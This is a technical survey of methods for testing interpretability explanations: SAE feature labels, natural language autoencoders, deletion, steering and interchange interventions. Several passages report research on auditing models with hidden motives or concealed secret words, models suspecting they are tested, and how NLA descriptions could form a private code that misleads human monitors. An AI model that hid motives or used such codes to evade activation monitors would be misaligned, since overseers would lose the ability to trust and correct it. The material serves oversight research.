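Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, randomly sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

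The neurons were active on 64% of the sentences that fitted their explanations. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The explanations covered 50% of the passages that activated the neurons, and the average F1 was 0.56. Pairing the explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so they did carry some information. But within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

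The simulation scores came from ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random passages will include one and expose the mistake.

Later studies use two-sided scores, but a small sample can still fail to show that a label is too broad. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a language model judges four active and four inactive passages per feature, and the score is the harmonic mean of the model's success rates on the two groups. If a label wrongly fits 1% of inactive passages, a sample of four will include one of those passages only about 4% of the time.

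It is more efficient to look for inputs that fit the label and see whether they activate the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. Texts written to fit the label "web development instructions" did not activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Texts written to fit "third-person singular verbs" also did not activate their feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Used alone, though, this method favors labels that are too narrow. If the pet neuron were labeled "dogs", every picture of a dog would activate it, and a tester who generated only dogs would never discover that cats activate it too.

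### Labels that change with the dataset

Even a careful test can mislead if all the inputs come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things such as a document or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who used only one of these collections could have settled on a convincing label that didn't fit the other two.

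The neuron was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences drawn from four collections and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is special.

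Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. A dataset's most extreme sentences in any direction will therefore probably be neighbors and have something in common. The researchers recommend testing on several datasets.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much automated scores vary with the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these factors caused more variation than the type of SAE, for all four scoring methods and both language models they tried. With simulation scoring on one of the models, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

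Average scores stayed fairly steady, which makes the problem easy to miss. But with three of the four methods, the ten features that scored highest on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten that scored highest on another. The rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4. Some differences between collections are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on novels, but that does not explain this disagreement, because both collections are general web text.

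Some labels fit data they were not derived from. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was labelled as a pattern related to made-up statements, based on a dataset of model answers. Its strongest activations in a separate collection of chats fitted the same pattern. GPT-5 also used the label to predict activations on 24 new cases, and the predicted and actual activations had a correlation of 0.67. That sample is small, and eight of the cases were top activations, but the label had passed the check on a second collection, which the labels for neuron 221 would have failed.

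### What the first-letter units tracked

Spelling allows a cleaner test, because a program can decide without error whether a word starts with b. Zhang and colleagues used 168,964 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the vocabulary of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and 36 SAEs trained on that model. They tested each SAE on each of the 26 letters, which gave 936 pairs. For each pair, they picked the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with the letter. They counted the unit as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it started with that letter.

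Only 5% of the pairs matched even by this loose standard, and no unit in any of the SAEs matched a letter exactly. Picking the unit with the best F1 instead also gave 5%. In the most common case (55% of the pairs), the unit was active on almost all the tokens that started with the letter, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total.

The extra tokens often had the letter in second place. Depending on the letter, the units were active on 25% to 90% of tokens that had it second but not first, and on 3% to 27% of tokens that had it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the units tracked roughly "the letter near the start". This description is also loose, since the unit for b was active on "getBean" and "listBox", where b begins the second word, but not on Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-".

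Held-out tests made the labels look much better than they were. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, wrote a rule to distinguish 30 tokens that activated a unit from 30 that did not. For b, the rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, not their natural proportions.

A rule's F1 score depends on the proportion of active tokens in the test sample. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 90% of the active tokens and 10% of the inactive ones. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, it accepts 90 and 10, for an F1 of 0.90. Across all 10,000 tokens, it accepts 900 of each, so half of what it accepts is wrong and its F1 is 0.64. Testing on fresh inputs does not correct for this, so the tester has to sample in natural proportions or reweight the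 results.

A probe on the same activations identified first letters with 95.8% accuracy, so the model had this information, but the SAE units divided it up differently from the alphabet. The test covered one layer of one model, and the inputs were single tokens after a few examples of the spelling task, so the 5% does not establish a general rate for SAE features. But the concept was very simple, and the researchers knew the right answer for every token, which nobody would for a label like "deception".

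### Who decides where the label applies

For most concepts, the judgments have to come from people, language models or existing annotations, and each adds errors of its own.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". With that error rate, most of the raters' reports that a rare concept is present will be false, just as most alerts would be false if unit 150 were used as an airplane alarm.

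Cost is the other obstacle. Having three raters judge a whole dataset for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this by showing raters mostly pictures that activated the neuron and that a cheap image model scored as likely to show the concept, then reweighting the results to correct for the uneven sample. They also combined ratings using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the concept is. If 1% of pictures show a lizard, a single "yes" raises the probability that a picture shows one to only about 6%, while three out of three raise it to 75%. This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it doesn't help when they all mistake the same newt for a lizard. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of their main study from $108,000 to $720.

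Language models are cheaper still, but the model that judges a label may miss the same things as the model that wrote it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use three models to label each SAE feature and three measures to score the labels. They treat agreement as a sign of reliability, though they accept that it may reflect shared biases, and they direct people to the cases most worth inspecting. Their system distinguishes labels that miss a pattern of spelling or grammar, labels that miss the topic or tone, and features with no coherent pattern. A better label can fix only the first two problems.

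Agreement with a published label is weaker evidence. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) score new labels by whether they agree with Neuronpedia's, but note that agreement does not establish that either label is correct. The reference labels can be poor. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the reference labels for a set of SAE features averaged only 43.3 out of 100 on simulation scoring. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up four important features on Neuronpedia and found no recorded activations for three of them. The fourth was most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly fit its label.

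Test items can also give away the answer. In fuzzing, a language model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features. The program that built the tests placed an average of 3.6 marks in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. When given the number of marks in the inactive passages, a rule that ignored the label and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

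A score of 83.8% is weak evidence about a label if a rule can beat it without reading the label. Chen did not find that the models were exploiting the count, though, and does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. A simple check is to shuffle the labels among the features. On passages cut at random points, one judging model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and 0.01 when it had shuffled ones. This makes the 0.33 much better evidence about the labels than the other scores, even though it is lower.

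Testing a label against existing annotations requires no new judgments, but any object the annotators missed counts as absent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses F1 scores to match SAE features with annotated attributes of images. It then checks each match on images that differ in exactly one concept, a kind of contrast set, to see whether the feature's activation changes in the right direction.

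### How far a good score goes

If a label scores high on a two-sided measure, using independent judgments of fresh inputs in natural proportions, this shows that the label predicts the unit's activity on inputs of that kind. This is label accuracy, and it may be all that someone searching a collection of texts or photographs needs. It does not rule out other concepts that fit the same inputs.

A label that passes a test against inputs may also fit other units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from two language models that human experts had labelled. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". In their notes, the experts recorded differences among these 101 features, such as being active in algebra or in scientific contexts. All 101 labels could be accurate,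 but someone who reads that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" would not know which feature was meant.

McCann proposes comparing each feature with those most similar to it. The judge sees one text that activates only the first feature and another that activates only a similar one, and uses the first feature's label to tell which is which. If the label "plural nouns" described both features equally well, the judge would do no better than guessing, and the tester would need a more specific label.

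A label can also be accurate without describing how the unit affects the network's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a label drawn from activating texts cannot specify what would change if someone suppressed the feature. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "periods" would be accurate in both cases.

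## Testing free-text descriptions of activations

A label describes one unit over many inputs, so a tester can use it to predict when the unit will be active. Some newer tools describe a layer's whole activation vector at one point in one text. A tester can't use a description such as "a children's poem that will probably end in 'rabbit'" to predict activations on other inputs, so simulation scoring can't be used to test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead test whether a second model can rebuild the vector from the description alone.

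### From vector to text and back

Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), pairs two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. A round of training works like this:

1. Run a text through the original model and record the activation vector h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
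2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description made up of four or five short snippets.
3. Give the reconstructor the description but not the original text. It produces a vector ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to bring ĥ closer to h, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favor descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

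The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always produced h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing h̄ gave an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

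The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers prevent this with a warm start and a penalty. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the guesses. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

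During the later training, the penalty lowers the verbalizer's reward as its wording moves away from what it would have written just after the warm start. This keeps the descriptions in fluent English but doesn't ensure that they are true. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude's guesses introduce their own biases.

### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that can be inferred from the conversation. The descriptions became more informative over training, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are evidence that training improves an NLA, but they don't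 show that these tasks require one.

The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information did not depend on the exact wording.

They also edited a description to see if the model's behavior would follow. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, to the model's activation at the line break:

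new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

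The edit is good evidence that the model was planning its rhyme, as the description suggested. Much of the rest of the description was wrong, including a quotation about a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the original texts. It found that 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about an entity, such as a person, and 24% of claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right but named a source the text did not mention.

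The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify, and the researchers worry most that the verbalizer's descriptions could include inferences that are not in the activation, since the verbalizer is a full language model. Each NLA also covers only one layer. When the researchers studied a model with a hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA for a layer near the middle mentioned the motive, but those from NLAs for a later layer mentioned only the individual habits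 that resulted from it. The method is also limited by the compute it requires, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

### Training from false descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which a natural language autoencoder (NLA) reconstructed activations well even though almost none of the claims in its descriptions were true. The experimenters trained two NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One had the normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

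After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true ones.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were still wrong. Training for reconstruction also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate than they had been after the warm start.

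Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. In another version of the experiment, every description in the warm start ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every vector, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement can survive training if it varies with the text, because it then helps the reconstructor tell vectors apart.

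The experimenters offer two possible explanations for the good reconstruction. One is that a few true details are enough to rebuild most of the vector. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims varied with the text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn, perhaps because they kept to similar themes. The first explanation has more direct evidence, but both could be right.

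The experiment used one small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the setup it was based on. Even the normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for larger models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, at 0.61, so choosing between the two by reconstruction would have favored the one with fewer accurate claims, although different models judged the accuracy of each NLA's claims.

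### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the right vector. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

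An invented code takes this to the extreme. Suppose that a model has only four possible activation vectors, one for each of four subjects, and that the verbalizer always writes the following:

| Actual subject of the text | Description |
|---|---|
| Airplanes | "This text is about whales." |
| Bread | "This text is about airplanes." |
| Chess | "This text is about bread." |
| Whales | "This text is about chess." |

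Suppose every sentence describing a vector is false, but each one reliably picks out a single vector. A reconstructor that has learned which sentence goes with which vector produces the airplane vector when given the sentence about whales. If it does this for every vector, it gets a perfect fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1. A describer and reconstructor that used true sentences would get the same score, even though a person who believed the false sentences would be wrong about every vector.

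Denamganaï proves the general point. Take any NLA, replace each description z with another one, s(z), according to a fixed rule that never gives two descriptions the same replacement, and have the reconstructor R undo the replacement before it does anything else. Then

R(s⁻¹(s(z))) = R(z)

so every reconstructed vector is the same as before, and so is any score based on those vectors. No reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions.

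Paraphrasing would not expose the code in the table either. "The passage concerns whales" means the same as the original sentence, so a reconstructor that relied on meaning would still produce the airplane vector. The paraphrase and French translation tests are therefore evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but not against one that consistently swaps meanings.

Comparing the descriptions with the original texts would reveal the swap. Another check is to use a reconstructor that was not trained with this verbalizer and so could not have learned a private code with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares this kind of reconstructor with one that was trained with the verbalizer, and also judges each claim separately instead of the description as a whole. Denamganaï tried an outside reconstructor on NLAs for two open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did no worse than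 the original reconstructor, which had been trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbalizer had developed a partly private code.

A complete swap of meanings is unlikely after a normal warm start, because the pair begins with descriptions that are roughly about the right text. A more realistic risk is that a description identifies the activation correctly but adds a false claim. Denamganaï tested whether readers could catch such errors, using about 95 conversations for each model. For each conversation, a program wrote a short true account, then changed one or two claims to make several false ones. A language model ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. Its scores were scaled so that 0% was its result with shuffled descriptions and 100% was a perfect ranking. The ranking model scored 12% for Qwen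 and about 25% for Gemma, but between 92% and 100% with the conversation transcript.

Picking out the right conversation was much easier. For Qwen, programs that used either the description or the activation itself scored 58% to 74% on the same kind of scale. The descriptions identified the activations fairly well but contained little reliable information about them, as Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts.

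Šekrst and Geld argue that the rabbit-to-mouse edit is not a counterexample, even though changing the description changed what the model did. They say the new words simply led the reconstructor to a different vector, and the evidence that this vector had something to do with rhyming came from the model's output, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and it makes the edit a better test than the score, because the description could have failed it. Šekrst and Geld suggest using such edits routinely. If changing a claim does not change the reconstructed vector, the score does not support that claim. If the vector changes, the tester can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model's behavior changes as the claim implies. They would also report claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and mark claims about its role as hypotheses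 until they pass such a test.

### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across many tokens and then check them by other methods, rather than treating reconstruction as proof that a description is correct. This worked well when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five such transcripts, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the suspicion independently of the descriptions, which did not have to be right in every detail to lead to the discovery.

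NLAs have also helped where researchers planted a secret and so knew the right answer. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors with an NLA found a model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that had instilled it. Auditors with other interpretability tools but no NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA's descriptions of how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word for most of the models.

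These results are good evidence that the descriptions have value even when some details are false. Recurrence alone is weaker evidence, because neighboring tokens often have similar activations and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can easily repeat a mistake.

Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is hardest to get where it matters most, as with a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. For example, they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the descriptions then tended to mention testing less often. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would respond in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that the NLA detects something related to testing, but does not show whether it is a belief.

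A missing theme is even harder to interpret. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and used runs without the hint to identify the answers it had caused. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' safety tests, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test less often than the model wrote this itself. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention the suspicion. Innocent-looking descriptions are therefore not enough reason for an auditor to clear a model.

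Besides the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The company tries to confirm the output of NLAs by independent methods before fully trusting it, and NLAs are too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. In December 2026, Lindsey said it was urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

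## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A label can predict a unit's activity perfectly even if the unit has no effect on what the network does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes one number, x, and passes it to three neurons, whose activations are (x, 0, x). The output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

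so the network simply returns the number it received. For x = 3, the activations are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. A probe could read x from the first neuron without error, but that neuron's weight in the output is zero. The third neuron has exactly the same activations and does all the work. No test that only compares activations with inputs could tell these two neurons apart.

Large networks can hold a lot of information that they don't use. In one type of layer in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 3,072 neurons affect the rest of the network only through 768 numbers calculated from them. Activity along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore has no effect on the output, but it may still vary with a concept.

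To find out whether a network uses a unit, a tester has to change the unit and watch the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of models that refuse harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusals, this supports only the claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, this shows that the change causes refusals, but only under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that the model normally relies on those activations to refuse, or that the change would work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

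The main interventions, from weakest to strongest, are deleting a unit, adding its direction, and swapping its value with one from another input. However, a weak test with good controls can give better evidence than a strong test without them.

### Deleting a unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted units from image networks, including a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set a unit's weights to zero to remove its contribution, then measured the network's accuracy on photographs it had not been trained on.

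Deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy changed little because it is averaged over 365 scene classes, so a 23-point loss on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

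With 365 scenes, accuracy on at least one will appear to drop sharply after almost any deletion. Zhou and colleagues therefore deleted random directions from the same layer for comparison, and the largest drops were generally smaller. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which scene's accuracy would drop most when a unit was deleted, using only the unit's overlap scores with labelled concepts. It was right 39% of the time on networks it had not seen, far better than guessing among 365 scenes, so the labels do carry information about what the units do.

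Based on these results, Freiesleben expected that deleting all 37 of ResNet's "airplane" units would do little harm. He relied on the average loss of about 8% from deleting a single unit, but that loss may be small only because other units carry the same concept.

Deleting units in groups gives this explanation some support. Zhou and colleagues deleted units one after another, each time picking the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, five deletions lowered accuracy on the class by about 28% and ten by more than 40%, while deleting random units made almost no difference. The experiment shows that the effect of deleting one unit is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a group. However, it used AlexNet, not ResNet, and the researchers picked the units for their effect on the class, not because they matched a concept, so it does not show that all ten units stood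 for the same thing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect" in language models, in which redundant pathways can take over the function of a deleted part. A deletion that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the network didn't use the unit.

Deletions that do change the output raise a different problem. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that it is unclear what value a unit should have when its concept is absent. Suppose a unit averages 20 on photographs with airplanes and 5 on photographs without. Setting it to 0 may not represent the absence of an airplane, because the unit may never normally have that value. Setting it to 5 seems better, but can still be wrong for a particular photograph. If the unit also responds weakly to runways, its usual value might be 8 on empty runways and 2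 on kitchens. Using 5 would then weaken the evidence of a runway in the runway photograph and add slight evidence of one in the kitchen photograph. Averaging the output over realistic values would be more accurate, but it requires a good model of which values are realistic and a lot of computation.

The other problem is that a deletion can push the activations outside the range the network produces for real inputs. Training did not shape the network's behavior there, so a drop in accuracy may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of a concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploited a similar weakness in methods that alter a model's inputs. The attackers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on features it should not have used.

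Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and avoid them. That seems too strict when a study has a good comparison. If general disruption explained the damage to youth hostels and bedrooms, deleting random directions should have caused similar damage. A deletion test with such a control supports the claim that the network relied on something the unit supplied, but a tester has to put something specific in to find out what that was.

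### Adding a direction

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction v to the activation vector while the network is running:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the direction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used steering to study the "grab it" and "rabbit" rhyme in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", repeating the test at different tokens. The intervention affected the last word only when applied at the line break before the second line, the one place where the planning features were active. If the intervention simply forced the model to output "green", we would expect it to work at later tokens too.

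Without that kind of detail, steering shows only that a direction can change the output. In the three-neuron network, the second neuron is 0 for every input, so it never contributes to the output, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 2. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can be very accurate even though steering along its direction does not reliably change behavior. A tester should also try random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output.

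### Swapping Texas for California

A swap replaces a unit's value with the value it had on another input. Researchers don't have to invent a neutral value, because the network produced the new value itself, though perhaps never together with the other activations. A swap also tests a more specific prediction than a deletion does, because the output should change to a particular answer, not just get worse.

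In the best-known example, the prompt is an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They used a simplified stand-in for the model to trace which features contributed to the answer, and sorted these into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They fixed the labels and groups before changing anything.
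2. They suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.
3. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features.
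4. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

After the swap, the model could easily have still answered "Austin" or produced nonsense, so the result is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, although Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside it. Their tracing showed separate groups of features for the state and for the answer, which counts against the possibility that the "California" features simply make the model say "Sacramento". A further check would be to ask for the state's largest city, where the same swap should change "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

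The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which such features do not normally take. Because the intervention did more than exchange natural values, the objection about abnormal activations still partly applies. The researchers also had to intervene more strongly to replace Texas with places that are not US states, and they suggest this is because such places fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

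Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the answer comes from the original model and could have contradicted the researchers' explanation. But they point out that the features the researchers changed belong to the stand-in. The examples are also successes chosen from a larger set of attempts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can use an intermediate concept like this, but not how often it does.

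### Counting successful swaps

A single swap may succeed by luck, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs. They first write their hypothesis as a simple algorithm, such as "find the state that contains the city, then give its capital". They also specify which activations are supposed to hold the state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the state in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the two agree:

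IIA = number of swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer / total number of swaps

Researchers often use distributed alignment search to find the matching activations. This method trains a direction, or a set of directions, until swapping activations along it produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Researchers then calculate the IIA on pairs they did not use in training.

In a hypothetical test with 200 pairs of prompts, 80 pairs name two cities in the same state, such as Dallas and Houston, and 120 name cities in different states. The tester compares the trained direction with two controls: a random direction in the same network, and a direction found by repeating the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights.

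| Test | Right on same-state pairs | Right on different-state pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction, trained network | 76 of 80 | 90 of 120 | 166/200 = 83% |
| Random direction, trained network | 78 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 81/200 = 40.5% |
| Trained direction, random network | 28 of 80 | 44 of 120 | 72/200 = 36% |

The random direction scores 40.5% even though it has almost no effect, because the right answer for a same-state pair is the original one. On the different-state pairs, which are more informative, the trained direction is right 75% of the time and the random direction 2.5%. But the search also reaches 37% on a network with no knowledge of capitals, so some of the 75% may come from the search rather than from anything the network learned.

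### Swaps through dormant pathways

A direction that passes a swap test may still have no role in the network's normal computation. In the three-neuron network, take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the neuron that has no effect on the output with the one that is always 0. A swap along a direction changes only the amount of that direction:

new h = h + (p′ − p)v

Here p is the dot product of v with the current activations, and p′ is the dot product of v with the activations from the other input. Suppose the current input is 3 and the other is 5. Then p is about 2.12, p′ is about 3.54, and the swap adds (1, 1, 0). The activations become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Swapping the third neuron would give the same output, although v does not involve that neuron. The first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and because v includes both of the first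 two neurons, the swap also changes the second, which can affect the output but normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects the position of the repeated name and uses this to select the other one. A swap with a version of the sentence that introduces John before Mary should therefore push the model toward "John". They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers "John".

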